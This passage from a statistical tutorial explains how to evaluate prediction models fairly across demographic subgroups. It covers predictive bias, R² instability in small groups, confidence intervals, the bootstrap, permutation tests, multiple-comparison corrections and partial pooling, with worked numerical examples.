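The model ranks the members of group D better than those of group C, but its predictions for group D are on average 5 points too low. In Cleary's equation, b₂ is 5. Half of each group scores above 50, but an employer who interviewed everyone with a prediction above 50 would interview half of group C and about a quarter of group D. (The last row assumes that predictions are normally distributed.) R² can also differ between groups without predictive bias. Groups A and B in the previous section had R² values of 0.64 and 0.25, but there was no predictive bias because their regression lines were identical.

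Aguinis and Culpepper, in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing*, show why regression lines differ between groups. One cause is measurement error in the test. If the slope of performance on true ability is β, the slope on test scores is β times the test's reliability, plus a term for omitted variables that affect performance and correlate with ability. A test that is less reliable for one group will therefore have a flatter line for that group.

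Even if test scores are equally noisy in both groups, predictions can be biased when the groups have different averages. Suppose performance equals real ability, the test has a reliability of 0.8 in both groups, and average ability is 60 in one group and 50 in the other. Within each group, the best prediction is 0.8 times the test score plus 0.2 times the group's average, so the intercepts are 12 and 10. At any given test score, members of the first group perform 2 points better on average. A single line for everybody will predict too low for the first group and too high for the second. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) makes the same point about machine learning models in general, that noisy predictors cause larger average errors for groups whose averages are further from the population average.

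Researchers disagree about how common and how serious predictive bias is in real tests. Most older studies found equal slopes but different intercepts, with tests slightly overestimating how well Black students would do. In 2010 Aguinis and two colleagues argued from a very large simulation that Cleary's method tends to miss slope differences and to find intercept differences that do not exist. Aguinis and Culpepper have since compared Black with White students in 247 college intakes, and Latino with White students in 264. In every intake, a model with separate slopes and intercepts fitted best. In 2022 Dahlke and Sackett measured the size of the bias and concluded that it is small and is mostly overprediction for minority groups.

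Both sides could be largely right, since a difference can be present in every intake and still be small. Aguinis and Culpepper argue that even a small difference matters to someone whose application failed because the regression line for their group was wrong. They also report that an earlier study found that nearly a quarter of the significant intercept differences stopped being significant after allowing for noise in the test.

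Trying to fix one kind of unfairness can introduce predictive bias. Zhang and colleagues analysed algorithms that adjust their predictions so that an employer hires similar proportions of each group. They showed mathematically that this adjustment almost always creates predictive bias, even if none of the predictors had any. Training rewards such an algorithm for inferring each applicant's race from the other information, so it can penalise the minority applicants who look most like the majority on paper, and these applicants may be the best qualified.

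In *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, Tay, Woo and colleagues start from the true score instead of the prediction. They call a model biased if people with the same true score get different predictions depending on their group, or if the model is more accurate for one group than for another. The first test can give a different result from Cleary's. Suppose the average true score is 60 in one group and 50 in the other, and the average prediction in each group is the same as its average true score. Suppose also that, within each group, predictions correlate 0.6 with true scores and have 0.6 times their standard deviation. The same prediction then means the same expected true score in both groups, so there is no predictive bias. But people with a true score of 55 get an average prediction of 58.2 in the first group and 51.8 in the second.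 This happens because an imperfect model pulls predictions towards the average of each person's own group, and the only general fix is a more accurate model.

### Why even the best model performs unequally

Pfohl and colleagues argue that even a perfect model trained on unlimited, representative data should not be expected to perform equally well for every group. They consider yes/no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease, for which the best possible model gives each patient's exact probability of a yes based on the available information. That model is right less often in groups where a larger share of patients have outcomes that are hard to predict from that information.

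Suppose 5 percent of patients with clear test results have a disease, and 40 percent of those with ambiguous results do. The best guess for every patient is that they don't have it, which is wrong for 5 percent of the clear cases and 40 percent of the ambiguous ones. If 80 percent of younger patients but only 20 percent of older patients have clear results, the error rate is 12 percent for younger patients and 33 percent for older ones. No model could do better with this information, so the error rates could be made equal only by making worse predictions for younger patients.

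Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation to find out how much of a gap comes from such differences between groups. The steps, for the older patients, are:

1. Choose something that may explain the gap. It can be the information that the model uses, the outcome or the model's own predictions. In the example it is the type of test result.
2. Train a second model to estimate the probability that a patient is older, given the type of result. If there are as many older patients as younger ones, this is 20 percent for clear results and 80 percent for ambiguous ones.
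3. Give every patient in the test data, young or old, a weight equal to that probability. The weighted data now contain the same mix of results as the older patients, 20 percent clear and 80 percent ambiguous.
4. Calculate the error rate on the weighted data. In the example, it is 33 percent.
5. Compare it with the actual error rate of the older patients, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. If the difference is near zero, the mix of cases explains the gap. If older patients had an actual error rate of 38 percent, the remaining 5 points would need another explanation.

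Li and colleagues did something similar by matching participants, but unlike weighting, matching excluded people who had no close counterpart.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on census data from California. Differences in characteristics such as age, education and work explained much of the gap in model performance between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. Adding race or ethnicity as an input also improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics predicted different outcomes in different groups.

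The method cannot distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by poor training. If a model predicted that everyone with an ambiguous result had the disease, it would be wrong about 60 percent of them. The error rate for older patients and the weighted error rate would then both be 49 percent. The difference would be zero, even though a better model could bring the older patients' error rate down to 33 percent. Evaluators therefore also need to check the model's fit, for instance by retraining it with more examples.

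Biased data are harder to deal with, because the evaluation can look perfect. In one simulation, Pfohl and colleagues kept 80 percent of the people with a "no" outcome in both groups, but only 50 percent of those with a "yes" outcome in one group and 25 percent in the other. People whose true risk is 50 percent would then appear to have a risk of 38 percent in the first group and 24 percent in the second. A model would learn these wrong risks and still look accurate on test data collected the same way. Evaluators cannot detect this from the data alone, so they have to know how people were selected. If selection instead depends only on the predictors and group membership, and the model uses both, its predictions stay valid for the whole population.

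Much of this carries over to numerical outcomes and R². The best possible model predicts the average score of people with the same information, and its R² is the share of the group's outcome variance that this information explains. That share need not be the same in every group.

The MSE is an average over people, so evaluators can calculate a weighted version directly. R² also depends on the outcome variance, so they need to calculate that variance with the same weights. The weighted R² is then 1 minus the ratio of the weighted MSE to the weighted variance. If they use the unweighted variance instead, the resulting R² doesn't describe either the original group or the reweighted one.

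Using the model's predictions as the explanation in step 1 works less well when the outcome is a number than when it is yes/no. With a yes/no outcome, a correct probability determines how often the prediction will be wrong, because 30 percent of people with a true risk of 30 percent will have the disease in any group. With a wellbeing score, men and women with a prediction of 60 could both score 60 on average while the women's scores are more widely scattered. A gap in MSE that remains after this weighting therefore doesn't prove predictive bias, since it can also come from a noisier criterion or from missing information about one of the groups.

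## Groups of two, five or fifty people

The most extreme values in the invented table are in its last two rows, which cover groups of five people and two people. For wellbeing, R² is −0.68 in the group of five and −8 in the group of two. For job ratings, it is 0.62 and 0.91. Groups this small can produce almost any R² by chance, so an evaluator should work out how much the values depend on who happened to take part before looking for a wrong slope or a noisy criterion.

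### Two people

These are the scores of the two people who described their gender another way.

| | Wellbeing | Job rating |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 50 and 52 | 40 and 60 |
| Predictions | 53 and 55 | 43 and 57 |
| Errors | +3 and +3 | +3 and −3 |
| MSE | 9 | 9 |
| Outcome variance | 1 | 100 |
| R² | −8 | 0.91 |
| Squared correlation | 1 | 1 |

Every prediction is off by exactly 3 points. R² differs only because the two people's true scores are 2 points apart on wellbeing, which gives −8, and 20 points apart on job ratings, which gives 0.91. If the second person's wellbeing had been 60 instead of 52, and the prediction had still been 3 points too high, R² would have been 0.64.

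The squared correlation is uninformative here because a straight line can pass through any two points. It is 1 in both columns and would be 1 for nearly any model.

The RMSE on wellbeing for these two people is 3 points, compared with 7.7 for women and 6.9 for men. By this measure, their wellbeing predictions are the most accurate in the table. Their R² is low because the group's mean happens to be an even better guess.

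Suppose the model were always wrong by exactly 3 points, and true scores in the wider population followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. With unlimited data, R² would be 1 − 9/100 = 0.91. The table shows what evaluators would find in small random samples from that population.

| People tested | A tenth of samples have R² below | Middle sample | A tenth have R² above | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
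| 2 | −10 | 0.60 | 0.93 | no finite value |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The model is equally accurate in every row, but with two people R² is negative about a third of the time. Estimates can also fall much further below the true value than above it, because R² has no lower limit when a sample's members happen to be alike, but it can never exceed 1. A table with many tiny groups will therefore tend to make the model look less accurate for those groups than it is.

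Hawinkel and colleagues found the same problem in simulations of cross-validation. When they calculated R² separately in each small test fold and averaged the results, the average was far too low. Some of the bias remained even with 100 observations in ten folds of ten.

### Five people

The wellbeing scores of the five non-binary people are less peculiar, but one person still decides the result.

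| Person | True score | Prediction | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 49 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 51 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 54 | 53 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 56 | 64 | +8 | 64 |

The five squared errors add up to 67, so the MSE is 13.4. The outcome variance is 8, so R² is 1 − 13.4/8 = −0.68. Without the fifth person, the MSE would be 0.75, the variance 5 and R² 0.85.

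A quick check for any small cell is to leave out each person in turn and recalculate R². Here that gives −2.30, −0.89, −0.68, −0.89 and 0.85. If the values vary this much, the cell's R² depends mostly on one or two people and is a poor measure of accuracy for the group.

That doesn't justify deleting the fifth person, because an error of 8 points is ordinary for this model, whose RMSE for women is 7.7. The other four predictions may well have been unusually close by chance.

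The squared correlation for the five people is 0.74, which looks impressive next to an R² of −0.68. But high squared correlations come easily in tiny groups. If predictions had nothing to do with true scores, and both followed bell curves, the squared correlation would still exceed 0.5 this often:

| People | Chance of a squared correlation above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |
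| 5 | 18% |
| 10 | 2% |

A high R² is harder to reach by luck than a high correlation, because the predictions also need the right level and spread. R² cannot exceed the squared correlation, and it is positive only when the correlation is positive. A useless model would therefore reach an R² of 0.62, the job-rating result for the five people, at most 6 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the model works for them.

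### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times with new people and computed the usual 95 percent interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the value that unlimited data would give.

For a correlation r between predicted and true scores, the usual calculation has four steps.

1. Convert r to z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)). For r = 0.6, z is 0.693. The conversion is necessary because correlations cannot go above 1, which makes their errors lopsided.
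2. Calculate the standard error of z, which is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of people. A standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from sample to sample.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors.
4. Convert both ends back to correlations.

With 50 people, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.6 is 0.39 to 0.75. With 5 people, it is −0.60 to 0.97, so the model might rank people almost perfectly or tend to rank them backwards. The interval can't be calculated for 3 people, because the formula divides by zero, or for 2, because it takes the square root of a negative number.

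Even with 50 people, squaring the ends of the interval gives a squared correlation between 0.15 and 0.57, so the model could barely help or be very good.

The RMSE is easier to work with because it doesn't depend on how alike the group's members are. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the interval is 1.6 to 18.9 for the two people's RMSE of 3 points, and 2.3 to 9.0 for the five people's RMSE of 3.7. Both intervals contain the women's 7.7 and the men's 6.9, so we can't tell from these data whether the model is more or less accurate for the smallest groups. An employer who trusted the job-rating predictions for the two people because of their R² of 0.91 would be relying on two errors of 3 points, which are also compatible with a typical error of 15.

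### How many people a cell needs

R² has an approximate standard error of its own:

standard error of R² = √(4 × R² × (1 − R²)² ÷ n)

Suppose evaluators expect an R² of 0.30 and want an interval of plus or minus 0.10. If the interval extends two standard errors on each side, they need a standard error of 0.05. The required group size is then n = 4 × 0.30 × 0.70² ÷ 0.05² = 0.588 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 235 people. Using 1.96 standard errors instead of 2 lowers this to 226.

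Archer, Snell and colleagues (2020) recommend this formula in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* for testing medical models on new patients. They ask for an interval of plus or minus 0.05, which takes 905 people at an R² of 0.30. Doubling the width to plus or minus 0.10 divides that number by four, to about 226, which agrees with the calculation above. They also give 235 as the minimum for any such study, but its closeness to 226 is a coincidence, because 235 is the number needed to estimate the spread of the errors to within 10 percent.

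| People in the cell | Approximate interval if R² is 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 235 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 905 | 0.25 to 0.35 |

Evaluators who don't know what R² to expect can plan for an R² of one third, where the formula gives the largest standard error. Even then, 228 people are enough for a margin of plus or minus 0.10.

Most subgroup tables include far fewer people than this. With 235 people in each, the 24 subgroups in the earlier example of gender, ethnicity and age would require 5,640 people. With random recruitment, it would take about 47,000 participants to fill the smallest ethnic group's six subgroups.

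Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe a model that predicted pain in people with chronic low back pain from brain scans and other measurements. When its developers tested it on 53 people, R² was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.60. Riley and colleagues calculated that a new test would need 886 people to narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.05, or 905 if the true R² was 0.30. With 258 people, the interval would still run from 0.31 to 0.49.

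Archer and colleagues cite advice that the formula works well for groups of more than about 50 people. In smaller groups it can produce nonsense. For the five people's job-rating R² of 0.62, it gives an interval from 0.10 to 1.14, although R² cannot exceed 1. For a negative R², it requires the square root of a negative number. At an R² of exactly 0, it gives a standard error of 0, as if the estimate were certain. Archer and colleagues calculate R² from the variance of the errors, which ignores a mean shift, so the standard error is only a rough guide in a group with a large mean shift.

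Estimating the mean shift takes fewer people than estimating R². In a blood pressure example, Archer and colleagues needed 769 people to estimate an R² of 0.5 to within 0.05, but only 31 to estimate the mean shift to within 5 mmHg, a quarter of the outcome's standard deviation. In the invented table, the model predicts the men's wellbeing 1.6 points too low on average, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.7 points based on 133 men. So a group of 50 can reveal a serious mean shift even when its R² is too uncertain to interpret.

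### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula. For the women's wellbeing R², it works like this:

1. Pick a woman at random from the 160, note her true score and her prediction, and put her back.
2. Do this 160 times. The resulting "resample" contains some women twice or more, and on average about 37 percent of the women not at all.
3. Calculate R² on the resample.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the values is the confidence interval.

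To estimate the uncertainty in an R² gap between women and men, evaluators resample each group separately many times and subtract one R² from the other each time. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) applies the same method to a difference in averages. A student timed the commercials in ten half-hours of basic cable television and ten half-hours of channels that cost extra. The averages were 9.21 and 6.87 minutes, and the bootstrap interval for the difference of 2.34 minutes ran from 0.87 to 3.84.

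The method treats the sample as if it were the population, so it works badly when the sample represents the population poorly. With the two people, A and B, there are four equally likely resamples: A and A, A and B, B and A, and B and B. Half of them repeat one person, so the outcome variance is 0 and R² is undefined. The other half contain both people, so R² is −8 again. An evaluator who discarded the undefined results would get an interval from −8 to −8, which wrongly suggests that there is no uncertainty.

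With five people, the bootstrap runs, but the results depend almost entirely on the fifth person. That person is missing from about a third of the resamples, and R² is positive in nearly all of those. In the rest, R² is always negative, because that person's 8-point error outweighs all the variation in the true scores. The interval mostly reflects one unusual person, and the resamples cannot show how common such people are in the wider population.

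Hesterberg points out that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow in small samples. For an average of n people, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), which is 0.99 with 50 people, 0.89 with 5 and 0.71 with 2. He taught the method to staff at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, who wanted to use it on a survey of welfare cheating with two people in each stratum. Their standard error would have been about 30 percent too small, however many strata the survey had. Drawing one fewer person in each resample corrects this for averages, but in a group of two it leaves one person, and R² can't be calculated from one person.

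Hesterberg says the common view of the bootstrap as a method for small samples is backward. Campbell (2020), in *A non-inferiority test for R^2 with random regressors*, reports that for R², neither bootstrap intervals nor intervals of plus or minus some standard errors do especially well in limited samples. Campbell prefers a method based on the F distribution, but it assumes a linear regression with normally distributed predictors and errors, so it does not transfer directly to a machine learning model scored on new people. In simulations by Hawinkel and colleagues with samples of 20 to 100, bootstrap intervals sometimes contained the true R² less often than they should have.

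### Is the gap between two groups real?

In the invented table, R² on wellbeing is 0.40 for the 160 women (standard error 0.060, interval 0.28 to 0.52) and 0.25 for the 133 men (standard error 0.065, interval 0.12 to 0.38). The intervals overlap, and many readers would conclude from that alone that the gap could be chance.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap gives the right answer here, but the correct test is whether the interval for the gap includes zero. Because the two groups contain different people, the variances of the two estimates add up, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.060² + 0.065²) = 0.088. The interval for the gap is 0.15 ± 0.17, or −0.02 to 0.32, which just includes zero.

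With slightly different numbers, the two approaches would disagree. If two groups have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping when the gap reaches 3.9 of those standard errors, but the gap is already statistically significant at 2.8. Significant means that a gap this large would arise less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real difference. Intervals that do not overlap therefore show a significant gap, but overlapping intervals do not rule one out.

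Hawinkel and colleagues predicted several traits of 62 rapeseed plants from gene activity. R² was 0.72 for the width of one leaf (interval 0.58 to 0.86) and 0.19 for the number of leaves (interval −0.30 to 0.67). The difference was significant (p = 0.017) even though the intervals overlap. The two estimates were correlated because they came from the same plants, and Hawinkel and colleagues accounted for this when they tested the difference. Evaluators need to make the same adjustment when they compare two criteria in one row of a subgroup table.

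The test for separate groups also applies to the gap in wellbeing MSE, which is 48 for men and 60 for women. If the errors are normally distributed, the difference of 12 has a standard error of about 9, so a gap this large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. The model made smaller errors for these 133 men than for these 160 women, but the data do not establish that it would do so for other men and women. On job ratings, the men's lead of 0.03 in R² has an interval from −0.10 to 0.16. Neither result supports the conclusion that men are "very slightly better served."

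Evaluators would need about 400 women and 400 men to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap between R² values of 0.40 and 0.25.

A permutation test estimates how often randomly formed groups would differ by at least as much as the real ones. For the television data, Hesterberg pools the 20 half-hours, labels ten of them "basic" at random, calculates the difference between the two averages, and does this 9,999 times. In 49 of the shuffles, the difference was at least as large as the real 2.34 minutes. Adding one to both counts gives 50/10,000 = 0.005, which he doubles to 0.01 because the difference could have gone either way.

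Shuffling people between groups assumes that, if the model works equally well for both, the groups are alike in every other way too, which is rarely true. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people and a model that missed 10 percent of the positive cases in each. The groups differed only in how many positive cases they had, about 160 in one and 40 in the other. At the 5 percent level, the ordinary permutation test raised a false alarm 12.2 percent of the time, when it should have done so 5 percent of the time.

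Shuffling spreads the positive cases evenly, about 100 to each group, which hides how unstable an error rate is when it is based on only 40 people. Dividing each gap, real or shuffled, by its own standard error, which statisticians call studentizing, brought the false-alarm rate down to 4.9 percent. The basic bootstrap had a false-alarm rate of 10.8 percent.

The same method works for numerical predictions. For the wellbeing gap, the steps are:

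1. Divide the gap, 0.15, by its standard error, 0.088, which gives 1.7.
2. Pool the 293 people and deal them at random into groups of 160 and 133. Each person keeps their own true score and prediction.
3. Calculate the gap in R² between the shuffled groups and divide it by its own standard error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 another 9,998 times. Count the results of at least 1.7, add one, divide by 10,000 and double the answer.

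The division matters here because the women's wellbeing scores vary more than the men's, and shuffling removes that difference. The subgroup analysis toolbox *meval* uses the studentized version for all its metrics.

Permutation tests don't solve the problem for the smallest groups, though. There are only 21 ways to divide seven people into a group of five and a group of two, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and the smallest two-sided p-value is double that, 0.095. A two-sided comparison of the last two rows of the table could therefore never reach significance at the 5% level, however poorly the model predicted for one of the groups. With two people, there is also no usable standard error to divide by.

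### A simulated group of ten

In *Beyond "Biased or Not"* (*Journal of Learning Analytics*, 2026), Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi measured how large a gap chance alone can produce. They simulated a yes/no prediction for 1,000 students, 10 of them in a minority group. They chose 10 because some studies use it as the minimum size for reporting a group. In both groups, 30 percent of the true answers were "yes", and the simulated model had a 10 percent chance of being wrong about each student.

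They then compared false-positive rates, the share of true "no" cases that the model labels "yes". In 100 runs, the middle 90 percent of the gaps between the groups ranged from −0.115 to 0.188. A researcher who saw only one run could have reported that the model was biased against the minority group, or in its favour, by more than 10 percentage points.

The range comes from how few cases a small group has. A group of 10 with 30 percent "yes" answers has seven "no" cases, so each error among them adds about 14 points to the group's false-positive rate. With no errors, the rate is 0, about 10 points better than everybody else's. One error makes it 14 percent, and two make it 29 percent, about 19 points worse.

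Other measures were no steadier, including the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. When the minority group had only one "yes" case, the gaps in AUC ran from −0.561 to 0.404 for a weak model and from −0.339 to 0.121 for a stronger one. Because the AUC cannot go above 1, chance could make the stronger model look much worse for the minority group than it was, but only slightly better.

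Choi and colleagues rightly recommend larger groups, confidence intervals instead of single values, and at least two measures of performance. They are also right to warn that a non-significant gap in a small group is not evidence that the model is fair. They recognise that collecting more data from marginalised students can reduce those students' privacy, and they suggest the bootstrap when collecting more is impossible.

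The last piece of advice is weaker than the others. They demonstrated the bootstrap on records of 3,630 students (2,381 women and 1,249 men), where it gave a sensible interval for the gap in AUC, from −0.004 to 0.069. They did not try it on the simulated group of 10, where an interval was most needed. The bootstrap is least reliable with so few people, for the reasons Hesterberg gives, and a narrow interval would make an untrustworthy estimate look reliable.

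For false-positive rates and other proportions there is a better option, which Choi and colleagues themselves use: Newcombe's method, a formula that holds up well in small samples. *meval* uses another method of Newcombe's for the AUC in groups of 50 or fewer, because the standard formula does badly there. R² has no equally simple remedy. For a group of 50, evaluators can bootstrap R² and treat the interval as a little too narrow. For a group of five they do better to look at the individual errors and the RMSE, unless they can recruit more people or borrow information from other groups, as the next section explains. (Whether to publish such a cell at all is a separate question, which the section on writing the report takes up.)

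### Many ratings from few people

Evaluators who cannot find more people sometimes collect more data from the ones they have. Suppose the five non-binary people each rate their wellbeing on 40 days, and the model predicts every rating. Their cell now has 200 ratings, more than the women's.

But the errors for one person tend to resemble each other. If the model overestimates someone on Monday, it will probably overestimate them on Tuesday too. When the errors for the same person have a correlation of ρ, and each person supplies m ratings, the number of independent ratings that would be just as informative about the average error is

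total ratings ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, this is 200 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.3) = 200 ÷ 12.7, or about 16.

| People | Ratings from each | Total ratings | Worth, in independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 16 |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 17 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same five people would barely increase the effective sample size. It can never exceed 5 ÷ 0.3, or about 17, where 0.3 is the correlation between ratings from the same person, because extra ratings add information only about those five people. Treating the 200 ratings as independent would make the standard error of the mean shift 3.6 times too small.

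The precision of the MSE depends on how strongly one person's squared errors correlate with each other. If the errors are normally distributed, that correlation is 0.3² = 0.09, and the 200 ratings are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. R² is harder to estimate because it also depends on the outcome variance, which comes partly from differences between people, and there are only five people.

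The bootstrap can handle repeated ratings if evaluators resample people instead of ratings and include all of a person's ratings each time that person is drawn. Hesterberg describes how Google does this to estimate the number of words per search. Each user receives a random weight that applies to all of their searches. This works very well with millions of users, but in a group of five there are only five people to resample, and one unusual person can still determine the result.

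## Comparing many groups and criteria at once

The permutation test and the interval for the wellbeing gap compared two groups on one criterion. A full table can have dozens of cells, and anyone who searches it for large gaps will find some, even if the model works equally well for every group.

### Forty tests, two false alarms

Suppose the evaluators measure the interview model's accuracy for eight groups on five criteria and test each of the 40 results against the rest of the test data at the 5 percent level. If there are no real differences, each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so a table will contain 40 × 0.05 = 2 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, 87 percent of such tables would contain at least one (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

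These tests are not independent, because the same people fill all five cells in a row. The average number of false alarms is still two, but they tend to cluster. Some tables will have none, and others will have several in one group's row, which looks like convincing evidence against the model.

Several methods correct for testing many gaps at once. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 40 tests a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.00125. Holm's version is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false alarm in the whole table to 5 percent or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method has a weaker aim, which is to keep false alarms to an average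 of no more than 5 percent of the gaps it flags.

For example, with five tests:

| p-value | No correction | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | significant | significant | significant | significant |
| 0.011 | significant | no | significant | significant |
| 0.020 | significant | no | no | significant |
| 0.045 | significant | no | no | no |
| 0.600 | no | no | no | no |

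Correcting for multiple comparisons makes evaluators miss more real gaps. With 400 women and 400 men, the chance of detecting a true gap between R² values of 0.40 and 0.25 falls from 80 percent to about 34 percent when evaluators apply the Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons. They would need about 840 women and 840 men to get back to 80 percent.

Running fewer tests therefore helps. Comparing every pair among 24 subgroups takes 276 tests. The toolbox *meval*, which uses Holm's correction, instead compares each subgroup with the people who differ from it on every attribute, which takes 24. For instance, it compares women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. This comparison leaves out older women and younger men, and it would not detect a problem if a model predicted equally badly for young women and older men. Testing only the gaps that look largest doesn't reduce the number of comparisons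 to correct for, because the evaluators have in effect already looked at all the others.

### Tests that seemed valid for one race only

In the 1960s and 1970s, American psychologists checked separately for Black and White workers whether employment tests predicted job performance. Many studies found a statistically significant correlation for White workers but not for Black workers, a pattern psychologists called single-group validity. If the pattern was real, employers were choosing among Black applicants using tests that did not predict their job performance.

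But most studies had far fewer Black than White participants. Suppose the true correlation between test and performance is 0.25 for both groups, and a study has 150 White and 50 Black workers. The study has an 87 percent chance of finding a significant correlation among the White workers and a 42 percent chance among the Black workers. Repeated many times, it would give these results:

| Correlation is significant for | Share of studies |
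|---|---|
| White workers only | 51% |
| Both groups | 36% |
| Neither group | 7% |
| Black workers only | 5% |

About half of the studies would conclude that the test works only for White people, although it works equally well for everyone. They would reach this conclusion by comparing two significance results instead of testing the difference between the two correlations. That difference would be significant in only about 5 percent of these studies.

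In 1973 Schmidt, Berner and Hunter compared the pattern in the existing studies with the pattern that sample sizes alone would produce if the tests were equally valid for both races. The two matched closely, and later reviews also attributed single-group validity to small samples. Personnel psychologists had made a similar mistake about workplaces. For more than 50 years, the dominant view was that a test could be valid in one workplace and useless in the next. This view rested on the widely differing results of small studies, but sampling error alone would have produced wide differences.

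Researchers then debated a weaker claim, that tests were valid for both races but more valid for White people. Hunter and Schmidt thought this difference was also largely an illusion, and criticised two researchers who disagreed for misjudging the biases in the evidence. Katzell and Dyer (1978) replied in *On differential validity and bias* that it was premature to dismiss the issue.

In studies much larger than the early ones, Berry and colleagues still found correlations 11 to 18 percent lower for Black and Hispanic people after correcting for range restriction. Differences of this size don't mean that a test works for only one race, and they are much too small for the early studies to have detected. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.25 from one 15 percent lower takes about 10,000 people in each group.

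### Why the gap between best and worst is too large

Reports often summarise a table by the gap between the best and worst groups. Suppose eight groups of 50 people all have a true R² of 0.30. The standard error of each group's estimated R² is about 0.108, and the highest and lowest of eight values from a normal distribution are 2.85 standard deviations apart on average. The expected gap is therefore about 2.85 × 0.108 = 0.31, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

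The gap grows as evaluators divide the same people more finely. With 1,000 people and a true R² of 0.30 for everyone:

| Groups | People in each | Standard error of R² | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.034 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.048 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 125 | 0.069 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.108 | 0.41 |

An evaluator who compared these gaps could conclude that the model treats 20 language groups much less equally than two genders, when the only difference is the number of groups. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed that this problem affects all six common summaries of disparity they examined, including the ratio of best to worst and the average distance from the mean. When they simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, every summary was too large on average.

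For the variance of the scores across groups, they could calculate how much too large:

expected variance of the observed scores = true variance + average squared standard error

Evaluators can therefore estimate the true variance by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance. Suppose the eight groups' R² values are 0.14, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41 and 0.46. The gap between best and worst is 0.32, and the variance of the eight values (dividing by 7) is 0.0116. The squared standard error, calculated at the average R² of 0.30, is 0.0118. The difference is slightly negative, which a variance cannot be, so the estimate is 0, and these values give no evidence that the model's accuracy differs between the groups.

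A confidence interval for this variance is harder to get because the bootstrap adds noise. A group's observed score already contains sampling noise, and resampling the group's members adds about as much again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both amounts from each bootstrap result, and they call this the double-corrected estimator. They tested it on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in all. A correct 95 percent interval should contain the true variance in about 95 percent of simulations.

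| Simulated groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The choice also mattered on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on 1994 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. In the test data, the smallest of eight age groups contained 0.1 percent of the people, or about 15. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in the share of high earners that the model identified. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both race and age, so the data were not enough to establish a difference.

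Their formula for the second correction applies to proportions, such as accuracy and error rates. For R², subtracting twice the squared standard error is a reasonable approximation in groups large enough for the standard error to be estimated reliably.

### Partial pooling

The estimate of the true variance can also make the R² estimates for individual cells more accurate. If true R² differs little between groups, a surprising result from 50 people is probably mostly noise, and evaluators should assume that the group resembles the others. Partial pooling moves each cell's result towards the average, and moves cells with fewer people further.

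Call the true variance between groups τ² and the squared standard error of one cell σ². In the version that Herlihy and colleagues derive, the weight on the cell's own result is

weight = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

and the pooled estimate is the average of the cells plus this weight times the difference between the cell and the average. Suppose the true R² of the groups has a standard deviation of 0.05, so τ² = 0.0025, and the average is 0.30. A cell with an observed R² of 0.50 would then get these estimates:

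| People in the cell | σ² | Weight on its own result | Pooled R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0012 | 68% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.0118 | 18% | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.1176 | 2% | 0.30 |

(The standard error formula is very rough for five people, and all three rows use its value at an R² of 0.30.)

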